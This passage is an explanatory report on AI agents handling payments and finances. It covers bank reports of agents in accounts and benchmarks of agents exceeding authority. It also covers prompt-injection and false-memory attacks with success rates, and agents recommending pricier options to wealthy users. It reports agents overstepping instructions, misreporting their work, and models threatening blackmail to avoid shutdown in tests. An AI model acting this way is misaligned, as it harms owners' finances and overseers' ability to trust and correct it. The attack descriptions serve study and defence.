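A similar payment failed because the card happened to have expired. The NZ Herald reports that Amanda Williamson, the AI director at Deloitte New Zealand, asked an agent made by Perplexity to order the ingredients for a pavlova. She assumed it would show her the final order first. Instead, it tried to pay at the supermarket New World, where she had saved a card that the agent could use without a security code. This case is less clear than Fowler's because Williamson did ask for an order, which could be taken to include paying without a last check.

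Removing the saved cards from the shops' websites would have stopped both agents. An owner who shares a shop login gives the assistant a way to pay, even if the task is only to look.

The NZ Herald also reports that in OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT Agent, a later product, asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases that required it. A 9% failure rate would be high for an assistant that shops every day, though the figure covers many kinds of actions and is no longer recent. AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes later safeguards under which ChatGPT asks before it buys anything and refuses high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse these tasks, so refusals are likely but not certain. The Dots wallet offers firmer protection because the owner has to approve each purchase, but it does not cover cards already saved with a shop.

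### What the banks detected in October 2026

On 22 October 2026, Axios reported that several of the largest American banks had detected outside AI agents inside their customers' accounts. The reporter, Madison Mills, said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password, which broke the bank's terms of service. In other cases, she said, the evidence suggested that agents had taken actions in customers' accounts without authorisation.

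One such agent called a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* cites Axios' unnamed sources as saying that some banks had tracked agents contacting call centres. If the agents were trying to settle a fee or a disputed charge, a call might well have seemed part of the job. But the owner might have had reasons not to complain, and a bank may treat a call from an unknown voice about an account as attempted fraud.

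These reports do not establish that any customer lost money. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports no confirmed losses from the activity. Mills told CBS News that the agents were largely following their users' instructions and were not hacking into accounts or draining them. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks in the story, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

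There was also a dispute about the word "unauthorised". *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, a Reuters report by Nair, Basil and colleagues from the same day, cites a person in the banking industry who said banks typically flag and block transactions by agents using customers' passwords. But the same person said these transactions cannot count as unauthorised if the customer shared the password.

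Much of the confusion about overreaching comes from treating the bank's permission and the owner's as the same thing. An assistant that logs in with a shared password to pay a bill its owner told it to pay breaks the bank's rules but doesn't overreach. An assistant that phones the bank unasked does overreach, even if it has an approved, read-only connection. The October reports describe both kinds of activity but give no numbers for either, so nobody can use them to estimate how often assistants overreach.

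A senior bank official told Axios that it was hard to tell one agent from another, or to know whether a customer had authorised an agent's actions, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026). A bank can see a login and a payment, but not the owner's request, which is in a conversation on another company's computers.

According to American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to be ready*, BioCatch sells banks fraud detection software that detects an agent, checks for signs that criminals are using it, and messages the customer to ask whether the agent may act for them. This should help to catch a stranger's agent. It would do less about overreach, because a customer who approves an agent, as Fowler presumably would have approved Operator, is not approving each action it takes.

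### How the banks responded

Several institutions had begun to restrict agents before the Axios report. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that the bank would not let in just any outside agent because doing so was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". The next day, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said his bank was working with AI companies to make sure that a person authorises money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The measures differ, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Several banks still allow access through open banking, in which a customer authorises an approved company to fetch account data but not to make payments.

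| Institution | Restriction | What it allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks outside agents that use customers' passwords | Data sharing through open banking providers |
| Citigroup | Bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions | Limited read-only access through approved providers |
| Bank of America | Restricts agents' access to accounts | A system in which a person approves payments |
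| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents from its platforms | No exception reported |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | Planned connections for balances and research that cannot move money |

Axios also named Wells Fargo among the banks responding to the problem. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reports that Wells Fargo and JPMorgan are revising their customer agreements to cover AI agents and liability.

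Schwab's planned connections will use MCP. As IBTimes UK points out, MCP does not make a connection read-only, so the protection will come from the permissions Schwab sets.

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, also gave a rare indication of scale. According to IBTimes UK, he put the number of blocked attempts by agents to get into accounts in the "tens and twenties" a week. Nair and colleagues quote him as saying that he receives a daily report and that "it's not many", which he attributes to people not using agents for their finances in this way. This is a tiny number for a brokerage with millions of customers, but it includes only the agents that Schwab recognised and blocked, and an agent that logs in with its owner's password may pass for the owner. The figure also includes every blocked attempt, whether or not the agent was doing what its owner wanted.

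TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* reports that banks are preparing to shut down customers' accounts quickly if an agent gets in without permission, and to restore them afterwards. A customer whose harmless assistant looked suspicious might be unable to pay anyone until the bank restored the account.

Other companies have imposed similar restrictions. The Blaze (2026) reports that Amazon and Kohl's have blocked outside shopping agents, and that United Airlines has stopped unauthorised agents from booking flights.

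### The argument for letting agents in

David Sacks, whom CBS News describes as the White House AI czar, objected to how Axios presented the story. He said that most of the activity seemed to come from agents that customers had authorised, such as Muse, and that it was "in no way" a cyberattack, even if it broke a bank's rules about who may log in. He argued that banks should support agents that customers direct, and gave the example of American Express, whose authorised connection in Muse lets users grant, limit and withdraw access. He called read-only permission a sensible interim step, but said that full write access using the customer's own password was a different category of risk that called for caution.

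Sacks is right that a customer's assistant is not a hacker, and Mills says much the same. But Sacks's contrast between authorised agents and attackers leaves out overreach, where an authorised agent does something the customer did not ask for, as Operator did when it bought the eggs.

Sacks's practical proposals are fairly close to what some banks are doing. Citigroup offers read-only access and Schwab is building it. Opinions differ more on what should come next. Sacks calls read-only access an interim step, which suggests he thinks agents should eventually be able to do more, while Moynihan wants a person to approve any money that leaves. In either case, a supported connection has an advantage over a shared password because the bank can enforce limits on it. Read-only access would prevent the hypothetical transfer from savings but not the phone call to the bank, which needs no write access.

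The banks also have commercial reasons for keeping agents out. Business Today notes that banks rely on cheap deposits, and that an agent could move a customer's idle cash to whichever account pays the most interest. A customer earning almost nothing on savings might want that service. Amazon blocks other companies' agents and directs shoppers to its own Alexa assistant. The restrictions are weak evidence of how dangerous these assistants are, because a company might impose them to protect its customers, its own business or both.

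### How often agents exceed their authority in tests

Tests measure how often agents overstep, which the bank reports do not. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines overstepping as acting outside the scope the user gave, even if no harm follows. The researchers collected 44 documented cases of overstepping and developed them into 286 tasks in ten areas of life, including finance. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what counted as finishing, and which actions the user had not authorized. The software did not block those actions, but the agent could always finish the task without them.

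The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6% for the worst, which used GLM 5.3.

Overall, the agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when somebody had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%), so owners can prevent only some of these cases by avoiding suspicious websites and emails.

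Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the runs in which they did not. This suggests that asking helps, but the agents chose when to ask, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways too. Asking also does not rule out overstepping, because an agent can ask about one action and go too far on another.

The researchers built the tasks from cases where agents had already gone wrong, so the 19.2% figure does not estimate how often assistants overreach on everyday errands. The same caution applies to *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), which tested office assistants in working copies of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services. Of its 44 tasks, 24 were safety tasks designed to tempt the agent into a harmful action. The researchers ran 7,224 trials using six models and four harnesses,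 in 33 combinations of model, harness and instructions. They scored each trial by comparing the contents of the accounts before and after. A harmful action that could not be undone earned a negative score, while doing nothing earned zero.

With full instructions on how to use the services, the agents succeeded at 39% to 64% of ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in 7% to 33% of the safety trials. Without those instructions, agents in the OpenClaw harness rarely acted unsafely because they did almost nothing at all. On OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most ordinary tasks (63%) and tied for the highest unsafe rate (23%). GPT-5.4 had the lowest unsafe rate (7%), partly because it refused several jobs altogether. The margins of error are wide, and Opus's true unsafe rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 40%. Newer models have since been released.

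"Unsafe" here covers obeying planted instructions and leaking confidential files as well as overreach. Some of the individual failures are overreach. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to do a one-time cleanup of an inbox and created more than 23 permanent filters. A financial assistant would be doing the same thing if its owner asked it to pay this month's bill and it set up a standing payment.

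In another task, a legal document prohibited agents from amending any contracts until the client had received notice. Agents violated this restriction in 0% to 67% of trials, depending on the model and harness. In one harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the restriction but dismissed it as an "embedded override" and changed all five contracts. The researchers had told it not to obey instructions planted in documents, and it misapplied that instruction to a genuine restriction.

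ClawsBench involves no payments, but *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave agents real money in the form of USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. The agents bought financial data for a client within a set budget, usually paying between a fraction of a cent and a few cents per purchase. The sellers were simulated and shared one wallet, so no household lost money.

Twelve models each attempted 80 payment tasks. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed, and 119 of those (about 12% of all runs) included a payment or budget error. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid every time. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 made no payment or budget errors, and each passed 79 of the 80 tasks.

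Paying twice did not always make the task more expensive. In one published example, Sonnet 5.5 paid $0.001 twice for the same sheet of data and spent $0.013 in total. Opus 5.5 refused to pay twice, bought the sheet from another seller for $0.010, and spent $0.022 in total. Chen and colleagues failed Sonnet and passed Opus. That makes sense as a test of whether an agent checks its receipts, but their error rate doesn't measure how much money a client would lose. Duplicate payments fall between overreach and being cheated, since the client had authorised purchases but not duplicate ones. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, also operates the gateway the researchers used to run all the models. Each model attempted each task only once.

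The choice of model matters at least as much for other financial limits. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated markets. In one scenario, GPT-5.4 broke a limit on position size in 2% of the cases where it acted, while its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, did so in 92%. In another version of the same scenario, none of the eight models broke the limit. A good safety result for one model may therefore not hold for a cheaper version or a different kind of request.

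A very low rate can also mislead. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a simulated bank in which people tried to trick an agent into making payments. At one level of the test, only 25 of 34,972 attempts led to a transfer that the bank's rules did not permit. But the paper warns that a permitted transfer may not be legitimate, because a list of approved recipients shows only where the money went. Such a list could miss overreach for the same reason. If an owner's credit card were on it, the hypothetical payment from savings would count as permitted.

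### Whether an assistant has taken money for itself

No publicly documented case appears to show an assistant taking its owner's money for its own purposes. The known losses from agents' crypto wallets had other causes. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes two such losses. In one, an attacker used a hidden message to obtain tokens worth about $150,000, and in the other, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens by mistake. The agents in the October bank reports seem mostly to have been doing what customers wanted.

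Agents also take surprising steps for mundane reasons. The same paper describes an OpenAI agent that, during training, uploaded a workbook to a public file-sharing site because its collaborators could not open the local copy, even though the task called for local files. The upload exposed the workbook to outsiders, but nothing in the account suggests that the agent had any purpose beyond getting the work done.

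In 2025, Anthropic put 16 models in charge of email at invented companies and told some of them that they would soon be shut down or replaced. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to reveal an executive's affair to prevent this. Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave few other ways to avoid it, and said at the time that it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The results show that a model can act against the people it works for under extreme conditions, but not that an assistant would steal from a savings account, because none of the models had a chance to do so.

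OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it overstepped its authority and deceived users about its work. These faults are closer to what an owner might encounter. A model could have both without having an aim of its own. For example, it might hide a forbidden step simply because the result then looks more like what the user asked for.

An assistant that both overreaches and misreports its actions is worse for its owner than one with either fault alone. The owner can often reverse overreach by cancelling an order or calling the bank if they hear about it soon enough, but misreporting takes away that chance. Operator's report of the egg purchase was wrong by almost $12, apparently because of a misreading, and Fowler had the correct figure only because his card company and Instacart kept their own records. Alerts from the bank or card company provide the same check on larger sums,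 as long as they go straight to the owner and not to an inbox that the assistant manages.

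## Assistants misled by text that others have planted

Anyone who knows an owner's email address can put text in the inbox that the assistant manages, and anyone who sends the owner money can put text in the transfer's description. Either text can contain a prompt injection, a planted instruction that the assistant mistakes for one from its owner.

Ordinary banking software is hard to fool this way because it keeps commands apart from content. The payee, the amount and the message go into separate fields, and nothing typed in the message field can change the amount. A language model has no such fields. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues point out in *AgentDojo* (2024) that it has no formal way to tell instructions from data. The software that runs the model can put marks around outside text and tell the model to obey nothing between them. This makes the model less likely to follow planted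 instructions, but it still might, because the marks and the warning are also text.

An assistant can't ignore everything outsiders write, because to pay a bill it has to take the amount and the account number from the bill. It can also mistake genuine text for planted text, as a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent in ClawsBench did when it dismissed a real legal restriction.

### Three abilities together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: seeing private data, reading untrusted content, and communicating with the outside world. The attacker needs all three, because untrusted content is the way to reach the model and outside communication is the way to get the data out. An assistant that reads its owner's bank records and email and can send messages has all three. Stopping it from sending email may not be enough, because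 it can also pass on data by filling in a web form.

An assistant that has write access and reads outside text could pay a thief. It needs only those two abilities, and it doesn't have to look at any private records.

Strangers can manipulate an assistant that has only read access to a bank account, because bank records contain text that other people wrote. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at Bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The text attached to a transfer of €0.02 could make the assistant in Bunq's app show the customer a personalised phishing message. Such an attack needs no write access, because it relies on the customer to act on the message. The account comes from Blue41, the security firm that helped Bunq with the problem. Customers can do little to prevent such attacks themselves,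 because they can't control what a sender writes in a payment description.

### AgentDojo's simulated bank

AgentDojo was an early attempt to measure the danger. Its banking section has 16 tasks for the owner, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and nine goals for an attacker, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal gives 144 of the test's 629 cases, and the rest cover office work, Slack and travel. Debenedetti and colleagues used software to check the state of the simulated accounts afterwards, because the planted text might also have fooled a model acting as judge.

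GPT-4o did what the attacker wanted in 47.7% of the 629 cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 33.9% and Claude 3 Opus in 11.3%. Command R+ did so in less than 1%, but it completed only a quarter of the owner's tasks even without an attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well. The attacks also disrupted the owner's tasks. GPT-4o completed 69% of them without an attack, but under attack it did the owner's task correctly and without harmful side effects in only 50% of cases.

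One defence reduced the attacker's success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. Before reading any outside text, the model chose the tools it needed for the owner's request, and it could use only those tools afterwards. An assistant summarising a bank statement doesn't need a payment tool, so planted text cannot make it pay anyone. But if the owner asks it to pay a bill, the payment tool must be available, and an attacker can use it too. In 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the owner's task were also enough for the attack.

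### Success rates for newer models

Developers have trained models to resist planted instructions, and the best ones now withstand almost every attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks through outside content, up from 96.23% in the previous comparison. OpenAI ran this test itself, using the same kind of automated attacker it uses in training, so Astra may do less well against unfamiliar attacks.

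Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 5 and its competitors on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an older Gray Swan result for Claude Opus 4.5. Two other sources cover more persistent attackers. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave attackers up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 browsing tasks and let them revise the planted text as they went. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 when it uses a graphical interface.

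| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Browsing, revised attacks | 64 | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Browsing, revised attacks | 64 | 65.2% |
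| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, earlier result | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, earlier result | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical screen, added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

The tests differ too much to rank all these models against each other, but within a test, an attacker who makes more attempts is much more likely to succeed. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would almost always succeed. The actual rate was 63%, which suggests that some situations are much safer than others, though an owner can't easily tell which kind the assistant is in.

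Planted text can also work much more often when the attacker is able to revise it. In BrowseSafe++, the original attacks worked on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, but attacks on it worked on 65.2% of tasks once the attacker could adapt them. An attacker usually can't see how somebody else's assistant responds, but could practise on another copy of the same product. Even an email that misleads only one assistant in 500 would, on average, mislead 2,000 if it reached a million.

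Added safeguards help, but how much depends on the setting. Anthropic reports that in browser tests of Opus 4.5, safeguards cut the share of successful attacks from 8.0% to 1.4% when the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Safeguards helped Opus 4.6 much less in tests on a graphical screen, but in a restricted coding environment the same model resisted all 200 attempts without them. An assistant that clicks through a bank's website is closer to the screen test than to the coding test.

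According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reports that no browser-based attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. That is an improvement, but even if the scenarios were a fair sample, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. The same article also notes OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

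Planted text can corrupt an assistant's advice more easily than it can trigger an action. In BrowseSafe++, attacks meant only to alter the agent's answer succeeded 40.6% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 81.4% against GPT-5.5. For attacks meant to change something in an application, the rates were 7.9% and 28.5%.

*Voluntary Servitude* (2026) found that products already in use can give corrupted advice. The researchers put a misleading review page online and asked four browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times for each type of attack. When the planted text exploited the agents' caution about safety, Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the attacker's listing in every trial, Perplexity's Comet in 60% and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%. A more ordinary planted instruction worked on Edge in 20% of trials and never on the other two. The test involved a single page and no purchases. But an approval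 prompt would offer little protection against such a recommendation, because an owner who followed it would approve the payment personally.

### False memories

Starting a new conversation normally clears planted text from the working record. But if the assistant has saved the text to its long-term memory, the text can cause it to redirect a payment in a later session. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation studied this in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), using ElizaOS, open-source software for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with ElizaOS managed more than $25 million at the time.

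The researchers began with an ordinary prompt injection. In a reply on X, a stranger asked the agent for cryptocurrency, and the agent sent some, first on a test network and then with real funds. A warning that outside text was untrusted stopped this attack.

It didn't stop false memories. ElizaOS kept its conversations with all users, on all platforms, in one database and gave parts of them back to the model as its history. The researchers planted text through the chat service Discord, where the agent's visible reply looked harmless. Later, a user on X who had never seen the planted text asked the agent to make a transfer, and it sent the currency to the researchers' address instead. This happened on a test network, so nobody lost money.

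Patlan and colleagues then measured the effect with 564 attacks on 135 multi-step tasks. They tested each of four models with three sets of instructions. One set had no specific warning, another urged caution, and the third told the agent to get the user's confirmation before any transaction. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest model, ordinary injections succeeded about 1.4% of the time on average, while false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. Even when the agent was told to ask for confirmation, false memories worked in about 40% of cases. Some false memories claimed that the user had already approved the action. Such a claim can lead a model to skip confirmation if the model decides when to ask, but it can't bypass software that requires approval for every payment.

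For this part of the study, the researchers placed the false memories directly into the agent's record. The 55.1% figure therefore measures how often an agent acts on a false memory it already has, not how often an attacker could get one saved. A personal assistant may be harder for an attacker to reach than an ElizaOS bot that shares its memory among strangers, but it still reads emails and web pages written by outsiders. Patlan and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by Johann Rehberger in which untrusted text could add false memories to ChatGPT or delete existing ones.

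Extra training worked better than warnings. After the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples that included false memories, the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. The test used 121 fixed attacks on single-step tasks, so it doesn't show how the model would handle longer tasks or an attacker who kept revising the text.

### Finding the cause of a strange payment

If an owner finds a $300 payment to an unknown company, planted text may have caused it, or the cause may be overreach or instability, as when Claudius made up a Venmo account. The bank statement won't show which it was, just as the blockchain records couldn't show the cause in the Lobstar Wilde case.

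An owner may not discover an attack by asking the assistant about it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public competition in which some attacks counted as successful only if the agent's reply also hid them from the user. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 rarely carried out the harmful actions, but every model remained vulnerable to sustained attempts. An assistant with a false memory that the owner chose a payee might also repeat it when asked.

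A detailed log is more useful. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends recording tool calls, authorisation decisions and the resources an agent has accessed. To find the cause of a payment, an investigator would also need the exact text the model received, since somebody may have changed the web page or deleted the email. Saved memories should have dates and sources. The log should also include any summaries made during compaction, because they could show that an instruction was lost.

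The investigator can then search for where the payee's account number first appears. If it first appears in a stranger's email, prompt injection is likely. If it first appears in the model's own output, the model probably made it up. If it comes from a saved memory, the search has to continue in the session that created that memory. Any planted text the investigator finds may not have caused the payment, because models ignore most planted text. Running the task several times in a test account, with and without the suspicious text, would give stronger evidence.

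The remedy depends on the cause. If the assistant was unstable, correcting the false entry and starting a new record may be enough. After a prompt injection, a new record won't help for long if the email is still in the inbox, because the assistant may read it again. The owner needs to remove the text and any memories that came from it, and change any passwords the assistant could have disclosed. The owner also needs to tell the bank, which may have a thief to trace and other customers to warn. Until the cause is clear, it is safer to assume an attack and withdraw the assistant's write access, even if that means paying a few bills by hand.

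## How knowing the owner's wealth changes what an assistant recommends

An assistant without write access can't pay anyone, but its owner may still follow its recommendations. If it knows what its owner can afford, it might recommend more expensive things, even if nobody has planted any text or paid for a favourable mention. In *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University tested this in about 325,000 trials. They had agents built on 13 models recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes to invented users. Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthy users than to poor users making the same request.

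### Thirty-two people named Alex

All the invented users were named Alex, so that names could not affect the results. They differed in five attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each attribute had two possible values. For finances, these were a high net worth and living from one paycheck to the next. The researchers created one user for each of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the 16 wealthy users and the 16 poor ones had exactly the same mix of jobs, health conditions, life events and neighbourhoods.

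For each type of purchase, the agents searched a fixed list of 200 options. The flights, all from Denver to Chicago, cost between $91 and $883. The insurance plans cost between $85 and $1,350 a month. The graduate programmes, all doctorates in computer science, ranged from a net gain of $20,000 a year for the student to a net cost of $61,000 a year.

Every user saw the same prices, so an agent could change what a user might pay only by choosing which options to recommend. With personalised pricing, a seller charges people different amounts for the same thing. Retailers want to use AI for that too, according to a consumer protection expert cited in CBS News' *Why AI could end the price tag as we know it*. An owner could therefore face personalised prices and recommendations that depend on their wealth at the same time.

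Each user made four kinds of request. For flights, these were a neutral "Find me a flight" and requests for the cheapest flight, the most comfortable flight, and a flight under $200. The researchers combined each kind with five openings that gave no hint of wealth, such as "I need to make a decision soon", so each user made 20 requests per type of purchase. The agent answered each request with five recommendations.

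The researchers repeated this under 14 conditions, which differed in what the agent could learn about the user:

- In one condition, the agent learned nothing about the user.
- In another, its instructions contained the user's whole profile, much as they might in a product with saved memories.
- In six conditions, the agent had a tool for looking up the user's attributes. All five were available in one condition, and each of the others blocked a different attribute.
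- In the remaining six, the agent saw the subject lines of ten emails and could open none, two, four, six, eight or all of them.

To compare the two groups, Priyanshu and colleagues used a measure that they call the discrimination gap. A plainer name is the wealth gap:

**Wealth gap = average price recommended to wealthy users − average price recommended to poor users**

To calculate the wealth gap, the researchers averaged the prices of the five recommendations in each trial, then averaged those figures over each user's trials and over the 16 users in each group. The gap is the wealthy group's average minus the other group's. A gap of $100 on flights means that wealthy users saw flights costing $100 more on average. The gap doesn't measure whether either group received good recommendations.

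### Results by model

The table gives the wealth gap when the agent could look up all five attributes.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Graduate programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $2,647 |
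| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | Unreliable |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |

The researchers excluded five results because the Gemini models often recommended options that were not on the list. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap on flights. It also had the largest gap on insurance among the reliable results, at $284 a month, or $3,408 a year. GPT-5.5 had the weakest overall effect of the more capable models after the researchers adjusted for how much prices varied.

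In the Claude and Qwen families, and among the three sizes of GPT-5, larger models had larger flight gaps. The smallest models had small gaps for different reasons. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials, so it often had no financial information to act on. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% of trials but hardly used them when it chose flights. Priyanshu and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can have information about a user's wealth without acting on it, though GPT-5-nano's insurance gap of $56 a month weakens the example.

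Six models, including GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models, looked up the user's finances in every trial. They were not required to use the lookup tool, and a request for a flight to Chicago does not clearly call for a review of the user's finances.

The models also tended to recommend expensive options to the same users. Across the wealthy users, the prices recommended by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is the maximum. An owner who checks one assistant's advice with another company's assistant may therefore get the same bias from both.

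### When a more expensive option may be right

The gap between the prices recommended to wealthy and poor users could come from showing wealthy users more expensive options, showing poor users cheaper ones, or both. Comparing each group with a condition in which the agent knew nothing about the user helps separate these effects. For flights, personal information raised the average recommended price by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor users. For insurance, it raised the average by $172 a month for wealthy users and lowered it by $14 a month for poor users, though the $14 reduction could be due to chance.

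The imbalance was greater when users made a neutral request. For flights and insurance, wealthy users' recommendations moved up the price ranking by an average of 35.9 percentile points, while poor users' moved down by 2.4 points, a drop that could again be chance. The agents mostly recommended more expensive options to wealthy users, and did much less to find cheaper ones for poor users.

This could still be good service. A wealthy traveller may prefer a direct flight in a better cabin, and a human travel agent who knew the client would probably suggest one. Priyanshu and colleagues accept this, and say that a wealth gap on a neutral request does not clearly show whether the user is better or worse off.

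The insurance recommendations are harder to defend on these grounds. Wealthy users tended to see plans with broader cover and lower deductibles (the amounts patients pay before the insurer contributes). But someone with large savings can most easily afford a high deductible, and may do better with a cheaper plan.

With graduate programmes, the poor user may be the one who loses out. The agents tended to show wealthy users higher-ranked programmes and poor users fully funded ones. Funding matters a great deal to a student with no savings, but one who made a neutral request might also have wanted to see the highest-ranked programmes.

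### "Find the cheapest"

A request for the cheapest flight leaves much less room for a defence based on comfort or taste. When users made this request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones:

**$336 − $128 = $208**

The agent's five recommendations averaged $336, although it had plenty of cheaper flights to choose from. The researchers set their $200 price limit so that about a quarter of the list, or 50 flights, would fall below it, and the cheapest cost $91. In an example the paper illustrates, an agent with no knowledge of the user offered the $91 economy ticket, but an agent that had found three emails about the user's finances recommended a $601 business-class ticket.

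Niloofar Mireshghallah, one of the researchers, argues that access to her inbox does not give an assistant permission to override her spending priorities. She says in Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals* that if she asks for the cheapest flight, "knowing I can afford more should not change that goal".

A more charitable explanation is that an agent that has to make five recommendations might put the cheapest flight first, then add more comfortable ones in case the user is interested. That would raise the average price, but the user could still pick the first flight. The wealth gap can't rule this out because it averages all five prices. However, Priyanshu and colleagues report that the models' responses rarely mentioned weighing price against anything else. In most cases, they offered the more expensive itinerary without disclosing that a cheaper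 one was available.

The result also varies greatly between models. GPT-5's gap on the cheapest flight was $21 and Claude Opus 4.8's was $20, so the model with the largest overall flight gap came close to treating everyone alike when the user asked for the lowest price. Some of that $20 may be due to chance, because the 13 models still had flight gaps from −$11 to $17 when the researchers blocked the agents from seeing users' finances.

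The strongest evidence that an agent disobeyed its user therefore comes from how Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest of the three Gemini models in the study, handled flights. "Cheapest" has an obvious meaning for flights, but the insurance request was for the cheapest plan "covering basics", and an agent could reasonably disagree with its user about what counts as basic.

The $198 flight gap for Opus 4.8 is easy to misread because it is an average over all four kinds of request, including the two in which the user asked for a low price. If the figures for each request come from trials with the same access to the profile, the gap must have averaged about $385 on the neutral and comfort requests. Opus 4.8 seems to have changed its recommendations a great deal when the user left the price open, but very little when the user asked for a low price.

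### A number instead of a word

When users asked for a flight under $200, the wealth gap came close to zero for most of the capable models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was again the exception.

Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent may interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user seems able to afford comfortably, so a $336 flight might count as cheap for a millionaire. A fixed limit such as "under $200" means the same for everyone. The agents' search tool also accepted constraints such as a maximum price, so an agent could have filtered out expensive flights before comparing the rest.

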